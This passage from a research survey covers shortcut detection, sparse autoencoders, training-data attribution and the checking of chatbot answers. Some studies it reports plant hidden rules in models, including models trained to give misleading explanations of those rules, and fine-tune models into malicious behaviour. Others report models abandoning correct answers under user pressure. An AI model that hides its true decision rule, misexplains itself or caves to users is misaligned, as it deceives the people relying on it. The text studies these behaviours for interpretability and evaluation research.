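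To find out, they planted shortcuts by adding an artefact (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the same artefact to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as defective if more than 85% of these images switched to the artefact's class, and as sound only if fewer than 10% switched for every artefact.

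They then tried three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution estimates how much each pixel contributed to a decision, usually shown as a heat map. Concept activation measures how much a decision depends on a concept the user specified in advance. Training-point ranking uses influence functions to list the training images that most affected a decision.

All three methods could help a user who already knew what to look for. Heat maps highlighted the tag and the stripes in images that contained them, and concept activation detected both when the user specified them as concepts. But heat maps didn't reliably reveal the blur, and concept activation missed it even when the user tested for it. When the user didn't already know about a shortcut, none of the three methods reliably revealed it.

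Heat maps also gave false alarms. The researchers compared them with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar. For X-rays of hands, the defective models' maps scored 0.65 to 0.81, but the sound models' maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though those models weren't using the tag.

In a final experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who hadn't heard about possible artefacts, the median rating for a defective model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the explanations, so the explanations made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the model. People who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3. Among participants who knew about the possible artefacts, only those using concept activation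 rejected the defective model, with a median rating of 2.

### A contrary result

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues reported in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations often contain a lot of information about unknown shortcuts. They worked with simple pictures of shapes. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and generated explanations for the decisions of all 200. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 140 of these models to recognise which ones relied on the shortcut, and tested it on the other 60.

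The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one set of shapes, heat maps scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Their scores were almost as high on pictures from unrelated classes that didn't contain the artefact, where a person would see nothing suspicious. Scores on another set were lower, at 0.72 to 0.83 for heat maps and 0.80 to 0.89 for influential training examples.

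Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the earlier way of measuring explanations. In a simple test, they replaced heat maps with random noise. The similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues had used for known artefacts still gave the noise 0.97, compared with 1.00 for perfect heat maps. Cardozo and colleagues' own score fell to 0.51.

The two studies reached different conclusions mainly because they tested the use of explanations under very different conditions. Participants in the first had to judge a model without examples of other models known to have the same defect, whereas the classifier in the second had learned from 70 models with the shortcut and 70 without it. The shortcut was "unknown" only in the sense that nobody told the classifier what it looked like. An engineer who has a single model and doesn't suspect a particular shortcut couldn't train such a classifier, because she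 wouldn't know which shortcut to plant in the other models.

Both results can be right, because an explanation can contain traces of a shortcut that nobody can recognise without labelled examples. But both studies concern small image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about language models.

### Splitting a hidden state into features

Many researchers who study language models have turned to sparse autoencoders. Like the substitute networks used to build attribution graphs, these describe a model's activity in terms of features instead of neurons. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) explains that a sparse autoencoder converts the model's activity into a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the original activity from that list. Researchers aim for each number to represent one feature that a person can recognise.

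In a common version, the autoencoder turns a hidden state h into a list of features f and then into a reconstruction ĥ:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features but usually a less accurate reconstruction. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They delete a feature by setting its value to zero, which removes its contribution from the hidden state.

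*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) used this to remove a shortcut from a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The task was to tell from a biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the labels perfectly.

The researchers found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's decisions and read examples of text that activated each one. They deleted the 55 they judged irrelevant to the task, such as those that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender instead of their profession, and 50% would mean no connection.

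| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deleting 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After deletion and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Deletion and retraining worked nearly as well as training on balanced data, even though the method used no biographies of male nurses or female professors. Deleting neurons was much less effective. Even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to delete, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

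A person using this method looks at each feature and decides whether it is relevant to the task, without having to name the shortcut first. But the researchers had built the gender shortcut into the data themselves, so they knew what an irrelevant feature might look like. Reading the features was also manageable only because there were 67 of them rather than many thousands.

### Whether autoencoders find unknown shortcuts

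*Position* (2025) urges researchers to use sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, but two tests relied on known shortcuts. *SAEBench* (2025) automated the experiment with professions and gender by using a probe trained on gender to choose the features. It therefore measures how cleanly an autoencoder separates a known signal, without the human judgement that might have discovered an unknown one. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the experiment with fewer features and less computing time, again using gender as the shortcut.

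*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders at first looked promising for identifying spurious correlations, but that simple methods without them achieved similar results. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that correlated features break autoencoders with too few features. A shortcut works because two things usually occur together, so an autoencoder may fail to separate them in the cases where a person needs to delete one and keep the other.

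*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) comes closer to discovery. It examines classifiers that detect malicious prompts and use autoencoder features as their input. The researchers trained a classifier on several datasets, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ ).

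Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in a classifier trained on all the datasets, but only 0.1 when one dataset is left out. Its retention is 0.1/2.0 = 0.05, which suggests that the feature was useful only because of some peculiarity of that dataset. A person can then read the passages that activate the feature to find out what the peculiarity is. This method can find a correlation that nobody suspected, but it would miss a shortcut that worked in all the datasets, because the feature's weight would barely change.

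### Hidden rules in 720 language models

*Pando* (2026) is the closest successor to the work of Adebayo and colleagues. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues planted rules in language models and measured whether various tools helped to uncover them. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named details. Each copy followed a secret rule that used between one and four of the details.

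Some copies had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some gave a confident explanation based on the wrong details, and some had not been trained to explain themselves. An investigator model (GPT-5.1) saw ten of a copy's decisions and proposed a rule. A second model then used that rule to predict the copy's decisions in 90 other cases. In some trials, the investigator also received the output of one interpretability tool.

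For copies with no training in explanation, predictions based on the ten decisions alone were 75.0% correct. Adding sparse autoencoder features gave 74.9%, and adding attribution graphs gave 73.3%. Only tools based on gradients, which estimate how much small changes in each part of the input would affect the decision, made a consistent difference. The best, relevance patching, raised accuracy to 79.7%.

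It helped more with finding the right details than with working out the whole rule. The score for finding details, which combines how many of the relevant details the investigator named with how many of its choices were correct, rose from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. This may be the more useful result for a tester looking for a shortcut, because knowing which detail matters is enough to design a counterfactual test.

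Asking the copies to explain themselves worked best when the explanations were truthful, with 81.8% accuracy. When the explanations were misleading, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly worse than with no explanation. A tester who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether the explanations are truthful or misleading.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. The output of several tools depended mainly on which details were in the text, and hardly at all on whether the model used them to decide. Autoencoder features were no better than chance at showing whether a particular detail was part of the rule. The test was limited to a small model and ten randomly chosen decisions, and a real investigator could choose more informative cases. But the test was easier than a real investigation in other ways, because the rule could involve only ten details, all of them named.

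There is no such list for a question like where Yutaka Abe died. Inspecting features for anything out of place may not help either. Someone reading the features of the profession classifier can see that gender should not affect its output, but a feature for Tokyo would look reasonable in an answer about a Japanese film director. They would already have to know that Abe died in Kyoto to recognise that feature as the source of the error.

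## Tracing an answer back to the training data

Someone who has the training data can look for the documents that led to an error, such as GPT-J's answer that Yutaka Abe died in Tokyo. Researchers call this training data attribution. Its goal is to find what shaped the model, which is different from finding a source that supports the answer.

The most direct test is to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. But that would take one training run per document, and a large model is expensive to train even once. Most methods therefore try to estimate the result from a single trained model.

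### The influence function

The best-known estimate is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Koh and Liang applied to deep learning in 2017. For a training example z and a question with its answer q,

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the usual training penalty. The gradient ∇L(z) lists, for each parameter, how quickly the penalty on z would rise if that parameter increased slightly. ∇L(q) is the corresponding list for the answer under investigation. The formula corrects one list using H⁻¹, then multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results.

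H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. H has a row and a column for every parameter and describes how the slope of the average training penalty changes as the parameters move. Where the curvature is high, removing one example barely moves a parameter, because moving it far would greatly increase the penalty on the remaining examples.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the answer and (3, −1) for a training example. Without the curvature correction, the example's influence is 2×3 + 1×(−1) = 5. If the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, dividing each term by its parameter's curvature gives 6/10 − 1/1 = −0.4. A positive influence means that removing the example should make the answer less probable, and a negative influence means that removing it should make the answer more probable. Ignoring the curvature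 here would make an example that worked against the answer look like one that supported it.

### Why the curvature must be approximated

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 64 billion billion entries, so no one can store it, let alone invert it. The gradients are also a problem, because there is one for every training example and each contains 8 billion numbers.

The simplest solution is to ignore the curvature and compare the gradients directly. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more careful method, TrackStar. It divides each number in a gradient by its typical size, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate. It then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers using random weighted sums and applies an approximate curvature correction to the result. Finally, it rescales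 the corrected gradients so that they all have the same overall magnitude.

The correction also uses the gradients of the test questions, which reduces the weight of anything the questions share. Otherwise, a shared phrase such as "is located in the following country" would bring up passages with similar wording. TrackStar computes and stores the compressed gradients once and reuses them for each new question. Chang and colleagues applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training data.

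EK-FAC, another common method, handles each layer separately and approximates that layer's part of H by combining two much smaller tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H has a trillion entries. The two smaller tables have a million entries each.

Even an exact calculation might not predict the effect of retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the penalty, which rarely happens with neural networks. The usual mathematical repairs change what the formula measures. Random differences between two training runs can also outweigh the effect of removing one example.

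Some methods avoid these assumptions by following the training run step by step. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that such methods assume a simple training procedure, although developers almost always use a more complicated one, AdamW. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and measured influence from 0.48 to 0.84 in one test on GPT-2, but from 0.16 to only 0.28 in one test on a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

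### Searching for matching text

Searching the training data for text that resembles the answer takes much less compute. BM25, a standard search method, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. In a search for "Yutaka Abe died in Tokyo", "Yutaka" counts for far more than "in".

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for exact matches between a model's answer and its training data. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest of these models, the data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion word parts. The tool stores the text in alphabetical order so it can look up a phrase without reading everything. It finds the longest pieces of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the most unusual ones, and retrieves up to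 ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

In one example, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data, and the user can open the documents and judge whether they are reliable. Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that a document caused the answer or that the answer is true. A false sentence that the model repeats from a web page would also produce a match.

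Text search can still help tell a learned falsehood from a shortcut. Finding "Yutaka Abe died in Tokyo" in the training data would make a learned falsehood more plausible. Its absence would be weaker evidence for a shortcut, because a document could make the same false claim in other words. Small changes easily defeat an exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in computer code broke long matches into short fragments that many documents shared, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first.

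### Text that states a fact and text that affects the answer

Chang and colleagues compared BM25 with TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. TrackStar was better by this measure.

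The passages that most affect an answer are often different from the ones that state it. Many of the passages TrackStar ranked highest did state the fact, but others only reinforced the model's general expectations about a type of relation, a common name or a frequently mentioned place. The most influential passages and those that stated the fact overlapped more in larger models and in models trained on more text.

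The test on extra training shows only what a passage adds to a finished model, so it may miss a document that taught the model a fact early in training and now has little left to add.

Results also depend heavily on how much text a method has to search. *TRAK* (2023) introduced a widely used gradient method and tested it on tracing facts. When Chang and colleagues gave this method 300 irrelevant candidates per question, it had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. (Each question scores 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on.) When the method searched all 19.6 million sentences in the test collection, its score fell to 0.001.

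### Invented facts with known sources

These methods are hard to judge on real facts because nobody knows for certain which documents taught the model those facts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by teaching Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, which it could have learned only from the researchers' documents. Some were about made-up functions that always return the same value. Others were arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues, for example according to whether a vehicle has stalled.

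They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, with different wording in each. For a fact with N documents, they measured recall, the share of those documents that were among a method's N highest-ranked. With 50 facts, random choice would give a recall of 0.02.

On the made-up functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and every other gradient method stayed below 0.35. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient method had recall above 0.32.

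BM25 did well throughout, mainly because the invented names and attributes were distinctive. A search for a made-up function finds only documents about that function, whereas a search for "Tokyo" finds a vast number of documents unrelated to Abe.

### How averaging hides the evidence

Yu and colleagues traced the failures to the way these methods score a document. The usual score averages over every word, but only a few words may contain the relevant information. Suppose two words in a 200-word document score 5 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.05, so an irrelevant document in which every word scores 0.06 would rank higher. If the method averages only the ten highest-scoring words, the first document gets 1.0 and the second still gets 0.06.

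The training penalty makes this worse by giving little weight to words that the model already predicts well. Yu and colleagues replaced it with the negative log-odds,

−log [ p / (1 − p) ],

where p is the probability that the model gives to the word. The gradients of the two penalties are related by

gradient of the usual penalty = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds.

If the model has learned a fact well, it may give the crucial word in a document a probability of 0.99, and the usual gradient is then only 0.01 times the log-odds gradient. For an incidental word with a probability of 0.2, the factor is 0.8. The usual method can therefore miss the words that taught the model the fact.

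In one test, a simple gradient method had a recall of 0.01. Using only the top ten words raised this to 0.30, and using log-odds alone raised it to 0.35. Making both changes raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all test conditions, the combination improved average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

The log-odds correction also helped on a collection of real facts. The researchers removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how much its accuracy fell. With the largest number of documents removed, the drop grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. This is stronger evidence than recall alone because it shows that the model depended on those documents.

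The experiments used single-token answers and facts the model had learned in a short period of extra training. The best number of words to keep also varied between tasks, and a researcher tracing a real error would have no known sources to use in choosing that number.

### Removing the sentences that support a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on two small GPT-2-type models that they trained from scratch, one on English Wikipedia and the other on part of a public collection called Common Corpus. For facts that a model had learned, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, as well as sentences with only one of the names if that name was fairly rare. They then trained a new model on the remaining text.

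The Wikipedia model's accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, and the Common Corpus model's fell by 3.7 points, from 18.8%. These scores cover facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the original text. A fact counted as correct only if the model chose the right answer for each of three wordings, from a list of usually about 30 options.

The net change was small because losses and gains partly offset each other. The original Wikipedia model knew roughly 660 of the facts. The retrained model lost 261 of those and gained about 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing text about one fact can make a model less likely to answer another question wrongly. For example, a model trained on less text about Warsaw may correctly name Prague, rather than Warsaw, as the capital of the Czech Republic.

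The models still got many facts right after the removal, though. They may have learned these facts from sentences the filter missed, or inferred them from what they had learned about each name separately.

The researchers then tested whether influence functions could find the removed sentences, using only facts that the original model knew and the retrained model didn't. They compared each sentence's influence on the right answer with its influence on a wrong one. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both names for the Common Corpus model, and at most 26% for the Wikipedia model. The methods did much better on some kinds of grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the relevant construction.

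A closer analysis of the Wikipedia model used a version of EK-FAC. Of the top ten sentences for each fact, 66% named only one of the two things in the fact, and 19% named both. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a typical sentence might mention Paris but not France. Another 4% to 9% expressed the right kind of relation with a different answer, such as the capital of Germany.

Some of this may come from the method rather than the model. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling all the gradients to the same length gives a name more weight in a very short sentence. But sentences with only one of the names are also far more common than sentences with both, so a model could well learn from them which answers are likely in general.

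### An error built from thousands of harmless sentences

The sentences behind the wrong answer "Tokyo" may be even harder to recognise than those behind a correct answer. The most influential ones might include a mention of a film premiere in Tokyo, a line from a biography of another director who died there and a dateline, none of which would look like the source of an error.

The influence of each document could also be tiny. In the Pile, 43 documents mention Abe with Tokyo and 14 mention him with Kyoto, so a model that simply followed these counts would give Tokyo a probability of 43/57, or 0.754. Removing one of the Tokyo documents would lower this to 0.750 and raise the penalty on the answer by 0.006. The answer wouldn't change until 30 of the 43 were removed.

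Adding up the individual effects doesn't solve the problem. In this example, 30 documents at 0.0058 each predict a rise of 0.17, but removing all 30 raises the penalty by 0.45, because each document matters more once others are gone. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, make the general point that the summed scores of documents do not equal the effect of the group.

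Coalson and others used EK-FAC to find the training documents that contributed most to a small model's toxic output. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores failed to separate toxic passages from common words and odd fragments in harmless documents. When the researchers instead targeted small clusters of words during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

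Tracing influence to individual words instead of whole documents may also help with learned correlations. A method like that of Yu and colleagues might show that a biography's influence comes from the word "Tokyo" a few lines after Abe's name. But a true statement that Abe worked in Tokyo is not undesirable, whereas toxic words are undesirable wherever they appear.

### Whether anyone has traced wrong answers

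Most of these studies trace correct answers. Chang and colleagues looked for text that supported the correct answer, even when their model had given a different one. Yu and colleagues traced facts they had taught their model, and Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts theirs had learned. A method that works for a fact stated in several documents may not work for an error that no document states.

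Some researchers have planted errors in training data and then traced them. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes a training set that mixes correct examples with others that have wrong answers or mismatched explanations. The planted errors that a method found depended on how the researchers defined the behaviour they were tracing. The earlier tests of training-point ranking on image classifiers also used planted artefacts. Planted examples look different from the rest of the training data, so they are easier to recognise than accurate sentences about Tokyo.

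*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) aims to trace undesirable outputs, including factual errors, to training examples. It argues that ordinary gradients are a poor guide because the effect of one example is spread thinly over a vast number of parameters, so it uses gradients of the model's hidden states instead. *HART* (2026) traces hallucinations to a type of error and to outside evidence about the facts, not to training examples.

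The most informative work so far on errors that nobody planted comes from Kang and Choi and from Sun and colleagues. They used counts to find patterns across many errors, but this method can't prove what caused a particular error.

A researcher who already knows that "Tokyo" is wrong could borrow the comparison that Sindlinger and colleagues used. For each training sentence z, they would calculate

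influence(z, "Abe died in Tokyo") − influence(z, "Abe died in Kyoto").

A high value would identify sentences that favour Tokyo over Kyoto, rather than sentences about Abe or cities in general. The decisive test would be to remove the highest-ranked sentences as a group, retrain the model and see whether it now answered "Kyoto". The researcher would also have to remove random groups of the same size and retrain each time, to rule out a chance effect of retraining.

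Different methods may also attribute the same answer to different training text. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Methods based on gradients, on a model's internal states and on shared words agreed little with one another about which examples mattered, although they agreed more often when comparing two examples at a time. A diagnosis from a single method is therefore weak until someone tests it by changing the data.

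### Facts never seen and facts not recalled

Researchers can also use open training data to check whether a fact appeared in it at all. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the public training data of OLMo 2 to sort answers into four categories.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in the training data | Robust memorization | Knowledge attrition |
| Fact not in the training data | Systematic generalization | Epistemic void |

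Tracing an answer back to the training data separates errors that look the same to a user. The model had no chance to learn a fact that was missing from the data, but if the fact was there, the model either failed to learn it or failed to recall it.

Ye and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from passages in the training data and counted how often the names involved appeared there, using exact matches. The 7-billion-parameter model got 54% of the questions right for names that appeared only once, compared with 87% for common names. Guessing would give 25%. But a linear probe gave correct answers about rare names an average score of 84%, slightly higher than for common names. The researchers conclude that the model encodes rare facts that it often fails to express. The probe score and the accuracy measure different things, so the gap between 84 and 54 doesn't show how much knowledge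 goes unexpressed.

They also tested whether models could label their own answers as correct or incorrect. They gave each model a question and the answer it had proposed. The table shows how often the label was right.

| Model size | Seen: academic text | Seen: web text | Unseen: news quiz | Unseen: current events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 28.0% | 34.3% | 61.3% | 66.3% |
| 13 billion | 62.5% | 55.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% |
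| 32 billion | 83.8% | 79.7% | 54.8% | 53.5% |

The largest model appears to judge its answers well when it has seen the facts and little better than chance when it hasn't. The smallest model shows the reverse pattern. It seems to label most of its answers incorrect whether or not they are, although Ye and colleagues attribute the pattern to indiscriminate overconfidence. The smallest model answered 75.5% of the academic questions and 33.9% of the news questions correctly. If it had labelled every answer incorrect, it would have scored 24.5% and 66.1% on the self-check, close to its actual scores of 28.0% and 61.3%.

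A similar calculation weakens the result for the largest model. It answered 83.0% of the academic questions correctly, so labelling every answer correct would have scored 83.0%, almost the same as its actual score of 83.8%. On web text, it scored slightly lower than this strategy would have. The high scores on seen material are therefore poor evidence that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for the balance of correct and incorrect answers.

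The unseen questions were also specially selected. They concerned events after the models' release, and the researchers removed any question that any of the three models had answered correctly even once in 11 attempts without multiple-choice options. This reduced the risk of including facts the models already knew, but it left only questions that all three had failed. Without this filter, the largest model's self-check scores rose to 66.9% on the news quiz and 64.3% on current events, which are still lower than its scores on seen material, but by much less.

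None of the four categories identifies a shortcut. If a model had seen Abe's place of death and still answered "Tokyo", the error would count as "knowledge attrition", whether the model had never properly learned the fact or a stronger association had overridden it. If a model guessed strangers' birthplaces from their surnames, its right guesses would count as generalization and its wrong ones as an epistemic void, although it arrived at both in the same way.

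A search for exact words can also miss a fact that the training data states in other words or only implies, so it may look as if the model never saw that fact.

### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

An influence function that starts from one answer tends to find text with similar wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a concept inside the model instead. They represent the concept as a direction v in the hidden states, which they can get from a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder. If f_v measures how strongly the concept is active while the model processes a test input x, the score is

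influence(z, v) = ∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This has the same form as the ordinary influence function, but it estimates a training example's effect on the concept rather than on particular words.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on models that had become malicious after training on mixtures of good and bad examples, such as sound and harmful medical advice. In one case, a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The ordinary influence function traced this answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", traced it to text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. The researchers also removed the examples each method ranked highest and retrained the model. This reduced the malicious behaviour more when they used Concept Influence's ranking.

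A simpler version measures only how strongly each training example activates the concept. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while the ordinary influence function took 1,161 seconds. The simpler version sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were very different from the test questions, as with mistakes in school mathematics.

The method suits a broad behaviour better than a single wrong fact. A direction for "Tokyo" would probably lead to a lot of text about Tokyo, with no special connection to Abe. A direction for a general habit, such as guessing birthplaces from surnames, might be more useful, but a researcher would need to suspect the habit before looking for its direction.

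### Access to the training data

Few people can use any of these methods on a commercial chatbot. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an outsider can do without the model's parameters. One option is to train a substitute on the same data and trace its answers instead. This worked fairly well when the substitute had the same general design as the original, even if their sizes differed. It failed when the designs differed, even if the researchers trained the substitute to imitate the original's outputs.

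All of these experiments depended on access to the training data. An outsider without that access has no examples to rank and can usually only try to infer whether a particular text was in the data. A substitute model trained on other text might make the same error, since similar associations appear in many collections of text, but that wouldn't show which documents caused the original model's error.

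The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A summary might show that a model learned from Wikipedia or film websites, but BM25 and influence functions need the documents themselves. If the training data is undisclosed, only the developer can provide those documents.

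## Why answers given without a source are hard to check

Most people who use a chatbot will never see its training data, but they can check an answer without it. A reliable biography is enough to show that Yutaka Abe didn't die in Tokyo. If the chatbot gives no source, the reader has to find that biography, and the easier ways of checking are much less reliable.

### What verification requires

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A system must supply a statement s together with P, one or more passages from a body of text such as Wikipedia. The statement meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, with the sentence "According to P, s".

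The statement has to be specific enough to check. In their example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check those words alone, because they don't specify who "he" is or when he was 25. The checker first has to restate the reply in full: George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. The source is a paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't mention his age, but the checker can easily work it out from the dates, so the reply passes the check.

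A statement can pass this test and still be false, for example by accurately repeating a bad website, because Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left out the quality of the source. To verify an answer, a reader therefore needs a definite claim, an identified source worth trusting, and a judgement that the source supports the claim.

"Yutaka Abe died in Tokyo" is a definite claim, but a closed-book answer comes without a source. The reader has no text to compare the claim with, and must decide where to look for evidence and when to stop looking.

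### When a search finds nothing

A biography that gives Kyoto as Abe's place of death contradicts the answer. A search that turns up nothing is harder to interpret.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about little-known people and gets 50 right. A reader confirms 20 of the right answers and finds no evidence either way for the other 80 answers. Of those 80, 30 are right, so finding nothing lowers the chance that an answer is right from 50% to only 37.5%. If the people were famous, the reader might confirm 48 of the 50 right answers. Only 2 of the remaining 52 would then be right, so finding nothing would be strong evidence of an error.

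Automatic checkers often don't distinguish claims that a source contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines a claim as supported if at least one passage in the chosen source clearly supports it, and as not supported otherwise, so both kinds of claim get the same label.

Searching also costs more than answering. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models write false news articles and a Claude agent with web search check them. Checking cost 3 to 169 times as much as writing, and the agent couldn't settle some claims without an expert or unpublished data. The cost gap may be smaller for ordinary answers, which are usually shorter and not designed to mislead.

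### Asking the same model

Repeating the question takes much less effort, but a learned association can produce the same wrong answer each time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed GPT-4.1's answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions, each asked 50 times. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and for 48% of those questions the shared answer was wrong.

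A user might instead challenge the answer. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) tested three kinds of challenge, in which the user expresses doubt, cites an authority who disagrees, or proposes a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 initially answered 92.9% of four-option questions correctly, but it gave a correct answer and kept it through all three challenges on only 57.4% of all the questions. A change of answer is therefore weak evidence that the first one was wrong.

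Suggesting a specific answer is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the right answer when it was suggested in 82.2% of the cases where the model had been wrong, and abandoned a right answer for 19.4% of wrong suggestions. But a user can suggest the right answer only if they already have it in mind. The small model SmolLM3-3B followed every suggestion, right or wrong, so its agreement was no evidence that a suggestion was correct.

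Asking a model for its reasons doesn't reliably help either. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), Zhu, Truong and colleagues had 19 students judge whether a model's answers to mathematics problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The study was small. In larger tests with language models as the judges, more accurate models tended to give reasons that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because their reasons for wrong answers were more convincing.

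For factual questions, rewriting the reasons in a clearer style made no consistent difference. The judges improved consistently only when another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked the facts and marked the doubtful claims. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this added 0.03 to 0.09 to scores that started at about 0.63 to 0.69. The improvement therefore depended on the second model not making the same mistakes.

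### Asking another model

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. That rises to 8.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 9.8% if the correlation is 0.36. In a study of 15 open models that used one type of linear probe to read their verdicts, the average correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. With that probe, the measured rate of shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% when the second model came from a different family. With another type of probe,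 it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The risk that two models will accept the same false claim depends heavily on the subject. When two models accepted the same claim from a collection of simple statements, such as comparisons of numbers, the claim was false less than 3% of the time. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, both models in a pair accepted, in their written answers, 21% of the false claims, after an adjustment for their tendency to answer yes.

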